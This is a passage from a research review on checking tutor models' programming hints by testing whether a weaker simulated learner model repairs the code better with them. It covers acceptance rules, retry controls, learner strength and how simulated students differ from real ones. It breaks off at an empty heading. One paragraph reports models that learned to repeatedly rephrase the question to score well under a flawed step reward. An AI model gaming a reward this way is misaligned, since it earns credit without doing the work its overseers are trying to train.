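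Phung and colleagues also tried giving the learner the hint itself. Precision fell from 94.7% to 89.3% on the algorithm programs, from 97.6% to 93.5% on the text pattern, and slightly, to 95.0%, on data analysis. Coverage fell from 76% to 56% on the algorithm programs and slightly, to 66.7%, on data analysis, but rose from 87.5% to 95.8% on the text pattern. These percentages are based on small numbers of hints. On the algorithm programs, the variant released 14, of which an average of 12.5 were good.

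The stated reason for testing the explanation instead of the hint is that the explanation contains more detail about the bugs and fixes, so it makes a bigger difference to the learner's success. That is sensible when there are only ten attempts to detect a difference. A hint that leaves some of the reasoning to the student may also do little to help GPT-3.5, so testing the hint directly could penalize it for something the rubric rewards. It makes sense to check the diagnosis with the explanation, and to check separately that the hint agrees with the explanation and doesn't reveal too much.

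GPT-3.5 can also reject a bad explanation, which makes the result harder to interpret. For the string-merging program, ten refusals would give the same aided count as ten failed repairs, zero. When GPT-3.5 refuses, it is acting as a judge model, and the result doesn't show what would happen to a student who trusted the explanation. Counting refusals separately would distinguish them from failed repairs without extra runs.

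### Explanations with no effect

An explanation that neither helps nor harms might restate the exercise or mention a trivial flaw. Its chance of passing depends on how often the learner repairs the program anyway. If all attempts are independent, the acceptance rule releases the hint with these probabilities:

| Learner's success rate, with or without the explanation | One round | At least once in three rounds |
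|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 49% | 87% |
| 90% | 66% | 96% |

Requiring the learner to succeed 50% of the time with an explanation blocks most useless explanations when the program is hard for the learner, but hardly any when the program is easy.

The rule accepts misleading explanations much less often. If an explanation cuts the learner's success rate from 50% to 20%, the rule accepts it in about 2% of rounds. So the rule mainly catches misleading help. That fits the 2023 results, in which nearly all the bad hints were incorrect, but the same check would help much less with a tutor model whose bad hints are usually vague.

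More attempts alone would not solve the problem. For a program that the learner repairs 80% of the time, going from 10 to 100 attempts in each set lowers the acceptance rate for a useless explanation only from 61% to 54%. It can't fall below half, because the aided count is as likely to come out ahead as behind. The rule also has to require a gain. The next table compares three rules for a program that the learner repairs half the time unaided:

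| Effect of the explanation | Current rule, 10 attempts per set | Gain of at least 3 in 10 | Gain of at least 8 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers success to 20% | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| None | 49% | 13% | 5% |
| Raises success to 80% | 95% | 60% | 87% |

With ten attempts, requiring a gain removes most of the useless explanations but also 40% of the very helpful ones. With 40 attempts the tradeoff is much better, but each round needs 80 learner attempts instead of 20.

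Requiring a gain in the learner's success has another drawback, which extra computing can't remove. If the learner already repairs a program 90% of the time, no explanation can raise its success by 20 points, so the system would withhold nearly every hint for that program. A student stuck on it may still need help. Phung and colleagues tried several simpler versions of their rule, but none that always required a gain.

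### Second attempts without help

A model that fails once may well succeed on the next try, whatever feedback it gets. Comparing its success with its unaided attempts helps control for this. Several other studies also score feedback by the correction that follows it, but most of them use weaker controls.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, gave models a question and a proposed solution, asked for a critique followed by a corrected solution, and scored the critique by whether the corrected answer was right. Earlier benchmarks had instead checked the critique's verdict on the solution, which is a poor guide to the critique's quality. Graduate students who read critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems found that 26% of the critiques reached the right verdict with faulty analysis.

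Half of the proposed solutions in RealCritic were correct, so Tang and colleagues used a baseline of 50%, the score for leaving every solution unchanged. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 84.6% after critiquing the proposed solutions, almost 35 points above the baseline, but 94.9% when it solved the same problems from scratch. Averaged over all eight datasets, it scored 55.1% after critiquing and 58.6% from scratch. Four of the six models did better from scratch, though one of them by only 0.2 points. The 50% baseline therefore doesn't control for the effect of a second attempt. A closer control would be to give the model the same proposed solution and ask for a corrected version without a critique.

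Tang and colleagues considered whether a model might ignore its own critique and solve the problem from scratch. They reviewed 100 responses by hand and found that 98% followed the required procedure. This shows that the model wrote the critique before the correction, but not that the critique led to the correction. Because the same model wrote both, the score also can't show whether the critique would help anyone else.

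*Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models* (Tonga, Clement and Oudeyer, 2024) uses a setup closer to tutoring. GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3-8B wrote hints on four exercises for French high-school students, and three weaker models played the students. When a simulated student gave a wrong answer, it was told so, given a hint and asked to try again. Correct answers stayed as they were, so accuracy could not fall. The study did not include a second attempt without a hint.

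How much a learner gains from retrying alone depends on the model. At the highest temperature, Mistral-7B solved one exercise 82% of the time. If its second attempts were as good as its first, retrying would raise that to 97% without a hint. GPT-3.5 solved the same exercise only 5% of the time at a low temperature, so retrying would raise that to about 10%. With GPT-4o's hints under one of the prompts, GPT-3.5 corrected an average of 92% of the wrong answers tested, far more than luck could explain.

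Even so, the hint may not fully explain the learner's success. In that exercise, a man eats a quarter of two quiches, taking an equal part of each, and the student must say what fraction of each quiche he eats. The answer is one quarter, and a common mistake was one eighth. A model told that one eighth is wrong could easily guess one quarter because that fraction appears in the question. A proper control would tell the learner that its answer was wrong without giving it a hint.

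Tonga and colleagues tried to keep the hints from giving away the answer. They instructed the tutor model, which had the correct answer, not to reveal any part of it, and they instructed GPT-4o, which checked the revised answers, to count a hint as wrong if it contained the answer. Yet the simulated students improved more with Llama-3-8B's hints than with GPT-4o's. The smaller model may have written better hints, or its hints may have given more away without stating the answer. The students' accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and Tonga and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyze the hints themselves.

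The same problem affects part of the study by Teo and colleagues. In their main condition, the stronger model interrupted 90% of the time, whether the small model's answer was right or wrong, so chance changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong should roughly cancel out. In another condition, the stronger model had advance information about whether the answer was right, and it almost never interrupted right answers. The net gain was 30 points, compared with 20 in the main condition, but some of the difference may come from giving second attempts almost exclusively to wrong answers.

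Fu and colleagues start from student programs that each failed at least one test, so any success looks like improvement. They also report how often GPT-4o-mini repaired the programs without a tutor, which is a more useful comparison. On their easiest dataset, it repaired 78.7% alone and 94.4% with suggestions from DebugTA running on the same model. On a harder dataset, it repaired 12% alone and 42% with suggestions. The tutored learner had up to three rounds of suggestions, so extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

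### Test suites, and questions without them

All these comparisons depend on recognizing success reliably. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes a share e of broken programs. A true success rate p then appears as p + e(1 − p), and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − e. If e is 30%, true rates of 20% and 60% appear as 44% and 72%, so a gain of 40 points appears as 28. Useless explanations also pass more easily, because the learner appears to succeed more often than it does.

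The problem is worse if the explanation itself leads the learner to an incorrect program that passes the tests. In the text-pattern exercise, GPT-4 sees the only test before it writes the explanation. If the explanation steered the learner toward a pattern that works for that one file but not for others in the same format, it would still count as a complete success. Tests that GPT-4 hasn't seen would guard against this.

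When a question has a known answer but no program to run, a model can compare the learner's answer with the reference. This is fairly easy because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. Tonga and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and, checking its judgments by hand, found about 98% of them correct, though they became unreliable at temperatures above 0.2. Teo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 the same way, even for riddles.

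Open questions often have no single reference answer, so researchers tend to measure the hint instead. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) lists existing measures such as relevance, readability, familiarity, answer leakage and convergence (how far the hint narrows the possible answers). These can flag a hint that is off topic or gives too much away, but they don't measure whether anyone did better with it.

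With an essay, the simulated learner can still write one version with the feedback and one without, but someone has to grade them. If a judge model does the grading, the trial is only as reliable as the judge. Feedback that encourages features the judge scores highly, such as longer paragraphs, will appear to work even if they don't improve the essay.

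## Why a weaker learner can be the better test, and how weak it should be

Phung and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the simulated learner because they expected an explanation to make more difference to a weaker model. To test that choice, they ran a variant in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations and also played the learner. The table gives precision and coverage in percent:

| Simulated learner | Algorithms | Text pattern | Data analysis |
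|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 at 100 | 91.7 at 100 | 93.3 at 100 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 at 92.0 | 93.5 at 95.8 | 93.1 at 96.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.7 at 76.0 | 97.6 at 87.5 | 95.5 at 73.3 |

Using GPT-4 as the learner was barely better than having no check. The system released 75 hints for the 79 programs, and raters judged an average of seven of them bad, compared with 8.5 without a check and 2.5 with GPT-3.5 as the learner. According to Phung and colleagues, this was because GPT-4 tended to repair the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. The system then counted those repairs in the explanation's favor.

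The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also asks the learner to fix any bugs the explanation leaves out. A model that is good at repairing programs can treat a wrong explanation as merely incomplete and fix the program anyway.

### Comparing the learners at similar coverage

GPT-4 released more hints than GPT-3.5, which makes the comparison less than fair. A filter's precision approaches the unfiltered figure as it releases more, so a stricter threshold for GPT-4 might have closed the gap. Phung and colleagues report no such variant. But GPT-3.5's coverage comes closer to GPT-4's under the looser rule, n₂ ≥ n₁:

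| Learner and rule | Algorithms | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, looser rule | 20 good, 1 bad | 24 good, 2 bad |
| GPT-4, full rule | 19.5 good, 3.5 bad | 27 good, 2 bad |

On the algorithm programs, GPT-3.5 as the learner released slightly more good hints than GPT-4 and 2.5 fewer bad ones. On data analysis, GPT-4 released three more good hints and the same number of bad ones. The evidence for the weaker learner therefore comes mainly from the algorithm programs, and a difference of 2.5 bad hints is too small to settle the question on its own. So it matters whether there is a good reason to expect a weaker learner to do better.

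### A simple model of the learner

Suppose a learner repairs a program with probability s by itself and with probability g when it has a good explanation. When the explanation is bad, the learner follows it and fails with probability c, its credulity. Otherwise it ignores the explanation and succeeds with probability s. Its overall probability of success with a bad explanation is therefore s(1 − c), and the filter has to detect the difference between this and g.

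The table applies the acceptance rule, with ten attempts in each set, to five invented learners:

| Learner | s | g | c | Success with a bad explanation | Good explanations released | Bad explanations released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling, credulous | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Strong, skeptical | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 89% | 38% |
| Very weak, credulous | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 12% | under 0.1% |
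| Middling, skeptical | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 95% | 38% |
| Strong, credulous | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 89% | under 0.1% |

The middling, credulous learner separates good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. The strong, skeptical learner behaves much as GPT-4 did, succeeding 98% of the time with a good explanation and 85.5% of the time with a bad one. The very weak learner passes almost no bad explanations, but it also rejects 88% of the good ones because it usually fails even with good help.

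How readily the learner follows explanations matters as much as how weak it is. The middling learner that ignores most bad explanations lets as many of them through as the strong learner that also ignores them. A strong learner that follows bad explanations lets almost none through, because its success rate falls from 95% to 19%. Replacing a strong learner with a weaker one therefore helps catch bad explanations only if the weaker one is also more likely to follow them. That is plausible for program repair, since a model that can't find the bug has little else to rely on, but it isn't guaranteed.

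The model also gives some support to the objection about coverage. If the strong, skeptical learner had to succeed in all ten aided attempts, it would release 82% of good explanations and 21% of bad ones. When 82% of the hints are good to begin with, this raises precision from about 91% to about 95%. With 100 aided attempts and a threshold of 93 successes, it would release nearly all the good explanations and about 2% of the bad ones. A strong learner's results can therefore separate good explanations from bad ones, but this takes many more attempts and a finely tuned threshold that would differ from one program to the next.

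### Are weaker models more credulous?

GPT-3.5's failures on the string-merging program suggest that it was credulous, unless many of them were refusals.

Better models aren't always less credulous, however. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested how well 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) recovered from a distraction. They took a problem the model could solve, cut its reasoning short, inserted part of the same model's reasoning about a different problem, and had the model continue from there. On mathematics problems that all 15 could solve, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, which scored highest on the ordinary mathematics tests, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model with much lower scores, recovered 98.4% of the time.

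Results on programming problems were similar. Three of the strongest models recovered 41% to 48% of the time, while three of the four weakest recovered more than 65%. These figures don't estimate c directly, because stray reasoning about another problem differs from a plausible but wrong explanation of the right one. But they are a reason to test a simulated learner's credulity separately when choosing one. One way is to give it explanations that experts have marked as wrong and measure how much its success rate drops.

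Whether the two models come from the same family may matter too. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024), a student model solved exam problems after reading a teacher model's worked solution to a related problem. The student generally copied the logical errors in that solution, so its exam score was a useful measure of the teaching. It followed the teacher's logic less often when the two models came from different families. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to the same family, so a GPT-3.5-sized model from another company might not have worked as well.

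Student models sometimes fail because of a missing import or a mistyped variable name rather than poor teaching. The researchers in the same study therefore let the student debug such slips before scoring its program. A hint validator could do the same, provided the debugging step didn't also repair the logical error the hint was supposed to address.

A strong learner might still be usable if the system counted only repairs that follow the explanation. Tang and colleagues wrote a prompt for a similar purpose in their study of critiques. It asks a model to flag responses that solve the problem before criticizing the proposed solution, or that identify an error and then bypass it with a new solution. A check like this might have removed many of the misleading successes from GPT-4's repairs. But it would require a judge model, which the trial with a learner was meant to avoid.

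Another option is to train the learner. *COFFEE-GYM*, a project on feedback about faulty code, trains a code editor to revise programs according to the feedback, then scores the revised programs with unit tests. These scores matched the true quality of the feedback more closely than scores from untrained editors or ratings from GPT-4-Turbo acting as a judge. Developers can evidently adjust a learner's sensitivity to feedback through training, without having to find a model of the right age and size.

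Some ordinary models are already sensitive enough to differences in feedback. *CriticEval* (2024) had InternLM2-20B-Chat, a mid-sized model, correct faulty answers using feedback from three sources. On tasks with objective scoring, it scored 7.15 with feedback from Llama2-70B-Chat, 10.33 with its own feedback and 50.50 with feedback written by people. The scores rose with the quality of the feedback, but not in proportion to it. InternLM2's own feedback received a quality score of 7.53, close to the 8.00 for human feedback, yet it helped far less.

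### Ceilings and floors

The table of invented learners shows two problems that test designers have long known. An exam has a *ceiling effect* when it is so easy that everyone gets nearly full marks, and a *floor effect* when it is so hard that everyone fails. A ceiling effect makes it impossible to distinguish good students from excellent ones. In the Rasch model, a standard statistical model of exams, a question is most informative about people who have a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

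With a simulated learner, the explanation takes the place of the person whose ability the exam measures. The learner and the program together act as the exam question. The Rasch model works with the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a good explanation adds 1 to the learner's log-odds and a bad one subtracts 1:

| Unaided success | With the good explanation | With the bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
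| 5% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |

The same explanation changes success by 23 points in the middle of the scale and by three to eight points near the ends. For a small change in log-odds, the change in success is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, so it is greatest at 50%. Chance variation is also greatest there, but it grows only with the square root of p(1 − p), so small effects are still easiest to detect at 50%. Detecting the same small change in log-odds takes about five times as many attempts with a learner that succeeds 95% of the time as with one that succeeds half the time.

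As the table shows, a learner that usually succeeds without help has more room to get worse than to improve, so it is better at detecting harm than benefit. The reverse is true of a weak learner. Since most of GPT-4's bad hints were incorrect, the best learner for catching them may be one that repairs the program unaided somewhat more than half the time but still follows the hints it is given. GPT-3.5 fit that description on the string-merging program.

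Very weak learners may also be unable to use good help at all. Li and Goyal gave ten of their models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems that they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that the models shared, none solved more than 9.2%, even when the help came from the model whose output they had been trained on. On programming problems the best figure was 47.3%, but most of the guiding reasoning there already contained the answer. A validator that used such a learner would reject good explanations along with bad ones, except perhaps those that gave away the solution.

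### Provers of middling strength

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, ran into the same problem while trying to improve mathematical reasoning. They wanted to reward a model for each useful step in a solution, as well as for a correct final answer. To score a step, they had a second model, which they called the *prover*, complete the solution from before the step and from after it. The step's score is the change in the prover's chance of success:

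A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the prover's chance of success from the partial solution s, and Q(s, a) is its chance once step a has been added. This is the gain from a hint, with a reasoning step in place of the explanation.

A very strong prover can finish the solution from almost anywhere, so every step scores about zero. A very weak prover fails from almost anywhere, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues varied the prover's strength by letting it make K attempts and keep the best one. If it always recognizes a correct answer, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance for a single attempt. Suppose a good step leaves p at 30% and a bad step leaves it at 10%. The prover's success then depends on K as follows:

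| Attempts (K) | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 97% | 3 points |

Their experiments showed the same pattern. When Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model searched for solutions, a prover with four attempts gave better results than one with two or 32 attempts. When they used Gemma models of different sizes as provers for one another, the 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion model, and the 27-billion model was the best for the 9-billion model. But the 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself. When they used the step scores to train models instead of to guide search, the 2-billion prover worked best for both the 2-billion and 9-billion models.

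These results make it hard to specify a fixed gap in size between tutor and learner. Setlur and colleagues recommend a *complementary* prover, which meets two conditions. Its scores must vary enough across the steps that the base model (the one being improved) might take, and they must not conflict too much with the base model's own chances of success after those steps. The improvement their theorem guarantees depends on the variance of the prover's scores and how well they align with the base model's. Some weak provers meet both conditions. For hints, the second condition would mean that the learner must benefit from roughly the same explanations as the student, even if its scores differ clearly between explanations.

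They also trained models by rewarding a strong prover's success after each step, without subtracting its success before the step. These models learned to rephrase the question over and over. A strong prover can still solve the problem after reading a rephrased question, so the useless step got a high score. A hint that merely restates the exercise would pass for the same reason if the check ignored how often a strong learner succeeds without the hint.

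### The same help can suit one learner and not another

A middling learner gives a clear result, but another middling learner might give a different result. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, looked at this by measuring how much small models gained from being given the beginning of a solution to a mathematics problem. The six models averaged two billion parameters, and each made eight attempts from each partial solution and eight from scratch.

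For all the models, correct partial solutions helped more as they got longer, while incorrect ones had little effect at first and then did increasing harm. Results for individual partial solutions agreed only moderately between models, and agreed less when the models' unaided success differed more. A partial solution might help only the weaker model because it reveals a strategy the stronger one already has, or help only the stronger model because it skips steps the weaker one can't fill in.

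Zhou and colleagues adjusted the six models' gains for each model's typical range, averaged them, and trained a scoring model to predict the result. They compared it with a scoring model trained on the same partial solutions to predict success instead of gain. When Qwen2.5-3B searched for solutions to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, it reached 78.0% accuracy at the largest search size with the gain-based scores and 66.0% with the success-based ones. Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.6% and 53.0%. This comparison supports keeping the unaided attempts in the acceptance rule, although the task is different. The gain-based scores also helped to select answers from Qwen2.5-32B, a much stronger model than any of the six learners.

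In a further test, they weighted the scores toward either the weaker or the stronger learners. Weighting toward the weaker learners worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, while weighting toward the stronger ones worked better for Qwen2.5-32B. This is limited evidence, since there was only one solver of each kind, but it fits the idea that the best learner depends on who the help is for. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn from a weaker model's labels. The value of a set of labels depends on which of its errors remain in the student after training, so the most accurate labeler isn't necessarily the most useful.

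Improvement from feedback can depend much more on the learner than on the tutor. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, play both student and teacher. They tested all 169 pairs on four kinds of task: olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, language puzzles and grid puzzles. The student had up to ten attempts, with feedback from the teacher after each failure. Depending on the task, the choice of student by itself accounted for about 80% to 96% of the variation in gain between pairs, while the choice of teacher accounted for about 1% to 13%.

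Ceiling and floor effects probably explain part of this. Llama-1B gained less than two points on the language puzzles and less than one on the grid puzzles, even with the best of the 13 teachers. But a learner's unaided success rate doesn't fully explain how much it gains. In competitive programming, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of problems at the first attempt and about 81% after ten, while Gemma4-31B started at 57.5% and finished at 91%. A validator that applied the same threshold to both models would measure their ability to use feedback as much as the quality of the feedback.

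The learner can still be used to test hints, because a validator keeps the learner fixed and varies the explanation. For a given student, the gap in final accuracy between its best and worst teachers averaged 9 to 16 points, depending on the task. The threshold has to be calibrated for each learner, because the 50% requirement that suited GPT-3.5 could be trivial for one replacement to meet and impossible for another.

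Cupiał and colleagues also include a control that many studies of feedback lack, in which the model retries without feedback. On the mathematics problems, repeated attempts alone raised accuracy by an average of 20.7 points, feedback from a second copy of the same model by 24.7, and feedback from the best available teacher by 36.9. The last figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the best teacher after seeing the results. Self-feedback added little beyond retrying, which suggests another reason why GPT-4 was a poor learner for its own explanations. Apart from information drawn from the failed test and the repaired program, those explanations contained little that GPT-4 couldn't work out by itself.

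### Choosing a learner for each program

A model that is middling on average may be very strong on one program and very weak on another. Researchers often deal with this by choosing the problems. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that ask a larger one for help, and kept only problems that the larger model could solve and the small one usually failed, which left the small model plenty of room to improve. A hint system can't choose its problems, because it has to help with whatever program the student submits.

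The system could instead choose the learner by running the unaided attempts on several cheap models, picking one that repairs the program perhaps 40% to 70% of the time, and giving only that model the explanation. It should then repeat the unaided attempts for the chosen model to get a new baseline. A model picked because it succeeded five times in ten may have a true rate well above or below 50%, and reusing those ten attempts as the baseline would carry that error into the measured gain. If every available model repairs the program nearly every time, the system could make the task harder by withholding information, or accept that the trial will detect only serious harm.

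Several learners could also check the same explanation. Averaging their gains would reduce the influence of any one model's quirks, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' six models, but each extra learner requires more attempts and another threshold to calibrate. None of the studies tested this on hints for students' programs.

### When the tutor is already very good

Filtering helps less when the tutor model is better, because there are fewer bad hints to remove. Suppose 98% of a tutor's hints are good, and the filter releases 54% of good hints and 22% of bad ones, the rates estimated earlier for one round of GPT-3.5's check on the algorithm programs. Out of 1,000 hints, 980 are good and 20 are bad, and the filter releases about 529 of the good ones and four of the bad ones. This raises precision from 98% to 99.2%, but the filter withholds about 451 good hints, or 46% of them, to stop 16 bad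 ones.

On those figures, the filter would be worth using only if a bad hint did more than about 29 times as much harm as a good hint does good. Sending the withheld hints to a human tutor wouldn't be very efficient either, because only about one in 30 would be bad, compared with one in 50 if the tutor checked hints at random. Further rounds would recover some of the lost coverage.

A more accurate filter could still be worthwhile. At the rates of the middling, credulous learner in the simple model, the system would withhold 49 good hints and practically all 20 bad ones, or about 2.5 good hints for each bad one. Almost all the remaining errors are rejected good hints. So when the tutor is very good, more attempts per hint and a learner that reliably understands good explanations help more than a stricter threshold.

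As tutors improve, the errors that remain in their feedback may also change in kind. A subtle mistake that a judge model misses could still mislead a weak learner, whose repairs can fail even if it doesn't recognize the mistake. This is probably the best argument for continuing to use a simulated learner. That argument doesn't apply to hints that are vague or give away too much, and those may make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

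Cheap models are also improving, which makes it harder to find a suitable learner for beginners' exercises. In the study by Cupiał and colleagues, Gemma4-E2B, one of the smallest models, solved about half of the competitive-programming problems at the first attempt. It would probably repair a faulty palindrome program nearly every time. Llama-1B solved about 1% of the same problems and might be too weak to follow an explanation. An instructor who switches to a newer learner because it is cheaper or faster could end up with one that repairs nearly every program regardless of the hint. The instructor might not notice, because the visible effect would be that more hints pass.

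## How simulated learners differ from real ones

GPT-3.5 was a useful check on GPT-4 because it often failed without help and tended to follow the explanation in its prompt, but these traits don't make it similar to a beginner. Several groups have compared simulated learners with real students, and most found large differences. However, the groups use the same name for three kinds of model, which make mistakes for different reasons.

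### Three kinds of simulated learner

A *weak solver* attempts the task as well as it can, and its mistakes come from its own limits. A *role-played student* is a model, often a strong one, prompted to act like a student. A *trained simulator* has had further training on records of students' work, such as answers, essays or successive versions of a program.

The bug in the palindrome program is that two names refer to the same list. A weak solver leaves the bug in place because it can't find it. A role-played student may detect the bug immediately and has to respond as if it hadn't. A trained simulator leaves the bug in place if students in its training records usually did.

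Phung and colleagues checked hints with a weak solver, GPT-3.5, whose failures were real rather than performed. Most of the published criticism concerns role-played students. Evidence that GPT-4.1 is bad at pretending to be a 12-year-old is little help in judging whether GPT-3.5 is a good test of a debugging hint. Some researchers combine the two approaches by telling small models to act like novices, and the resulting errors may be partly real and partly performed.

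### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues call the main difficulty with role-playing the *competence paradox*. A model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. Prompting doesn't remove the model's expert knowledge, which still shapes its answers, so its errors tend to look like small departures from a good solution. A real student's errors often have a stable cause. For example, a student who thinks that assigning a list to a second name makes a copy will get every program wrong where the difference matters, while a role-played student may make the mistake in one program and avoid it in the next.

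Similar problems occur outside tutoring. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people do, and role-played characters revealed knowledge they shouldn't have had.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. It should apply its misconception consistently wherever the misconception is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from its stated gaps in knowledge, and they should stay the same when someone rewords the problem. Everywhere else, it should perform at its supposed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. To make these requirements testable, they want developers to state what the learner knows, which strategies and resources it can use, what causes its errors, and how all of this changes under instruction. They call this statement an *epistemic state specification*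 and define five levels:

| Level | What the developers specify |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing |
| E1 | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or typical errors |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal, such as the position in a curriculum |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions or incomplete procedures that cause the errors |
| E4 | A state, and rules for changing it, learned from or calibrated on records of real students |

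GPT-3.5 in the hint check would be at E0, since nobody specified what it knows about Python. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments, so they haven't shown that a higher level produces a better simulator, let alone a better hint check. But specifying what the learner knows would make some failures easier to spot. If a developer states that the learner doesn't know about `.copy()`, a repair that uses it clearly violates the specification.

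Reading a hint doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a text. The hint affects the model's answer only while it is in the prompt. Each of GPT-3.5's ten attempts with an explanation therefore started from the same state, and none could build on the others. Aided success measures how well the model can use a text in its prompt, so it can't measure whether a student would remember the lesson next week.

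According to Yuan and colleagues, simulators that learn only through the prompt often jump from novice to expert, and their ability may vary from turn to turn or with the phrasing. The researchers recommend keeping a separate record of the learner's state, with an explicit rule for updating it, and using the language model to write the learner's words. The record and rule are important for simulating a term of tutoring, but they probably matter much less for checking one hint on one bug.

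Role-played students can also drift out of character. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, gave five models student personas with different levels of ADHD-related traits and had them talk for nine turns. The personas' answers to a self-report questionnaire stayed stable, but in unscripted conversations, other models' ratings of the assigned behavior fell over time when the traits were moderate or strong. Asking fixed questions about particular school situations reduced the drift by up to 97%. A hint validator gives its learner one short task at a time, so drift is mainly a problem for simulated tutoring conversations.

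### Simulating the next turn in a tutoring dialogue

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested role-played students and trained simulators against real conversations. They used chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which a human tutor helps a middle-school student with a multiple-choice mathematics problem. They trained and tuned their models on 1,529 dialogues and tested them on another 382. At each point where the student had written something, the simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the next student turn. Scarlatos and colleagues then compared it with what the student had actually written, using seven measures:

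- **Dialogue act:** whether both turns do the same kind of thing, such as answer a question or ask for information.
- **Correctness:** whether both are right or both are wrong, when the tutor has asked a question.
- **Error:** whether the simulated turn contains the same mistake, when the real student made one.
- **Knowledge:** whether the turn changes an estimate of the student's skills by a similar amount. A separate model makes the estimate.
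- **Meaning:** how close the two turns are in a numerical representation of their meaning.
- **Wording:** how much of the real turn's wording appears in the simulated one.
- **Tutor's reply:** how likely the real tutor's next message is after the simulated turn, according to a model trained on the tutors' messages.

For role-playing, they prompted GPT-4.1 in several ways and also tried GPT-5 mini, a model that reasons before it answers. For the trained simulators, they used two much smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them to reproduce the students' turns. One further prompt gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the student behaved in the very conversation it had to simulate. No real application could do this, but it shows how well prompting works when the model has inside information. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1:

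| Measure | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, with the summary | Llama 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Tutor's reply | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The plain prompt reproduced the student's actual mistake 2% of the time. The trained models did so 5% to 8% of the time, depending on their size and training. GPT-4.1 with the summary reached 19%. GPT-5 mini did worst, at 0.9%, even though its prompt described the criteria its answers would be judged by.

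The error measure covers only the turns in which the real student was wrong, and a simulator scores zero on such a turn whether it answers correctly or makes a different mistake. A model that erred in a fifth of those turns and made the student's mistake in a tenth of those errors would score 2%. Prompted models gave correct answers far more often than the students did. This also explains their good scores for correctness, because most of the students' answers were right and a simulator that is usually right matches them fairly often.

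In a second stage of training, Scarlatos and colleagues trained the Llama models to prefer candidate turns that scored well across the seven measures. Most scores rose slightly, but the already low share of matching errors fell from 8.2% to 5.8% for the smaller model and from 6.6% to 5.3% for the larger one. The researchers suspect that matching errors were too rare among the candidates for the models to learn from them.

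Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked part of the results by hand. They found the student's error in 2 of 49 relevant turns (4%) with the plain prompt, 3 (6%) with the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 12 (24%) with the summary. The apparent advantage of training over plain prompting is therefore only one turn in this sample, while the advantage of the summary is much clearer.

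Nobody knows the highest score a simulator could reach. Even a perfect one would score below 100%, because the same student might make a different slip on another day.

Simulated learners also differ from real ones in how they write. Real students wrote 4.1 words per turn on average. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 when its prompt included an example dialogue, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model wrote 2.3 after its second stage of training. When a tutor asked one student whether they were happy to enter their answer, the student wrote "yes". A trained model wrote "yes thank you", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option it would enter. Prompted models also asked for information too often, and they rarely went off topic or gave a simple acknowledgement. The trained models had a more realistic mix of these types of turn, but they seldom reproduced the students' typos and wrote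 in much the same way whichever student they were simulating.

Only some of these differences matter when checking a hint. A validator doesn't have to predict a student's mistake, because the student has already submitted the program containing it. A weak solver's writing style doesn't matter either, as long as its program runs. The differences matter more when testing a conversational tutor, since a tutor that works well with talkative, cooperative and usually correct simulated students may not respond well to a real student who says "idk".

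### StudentSim and its two scores

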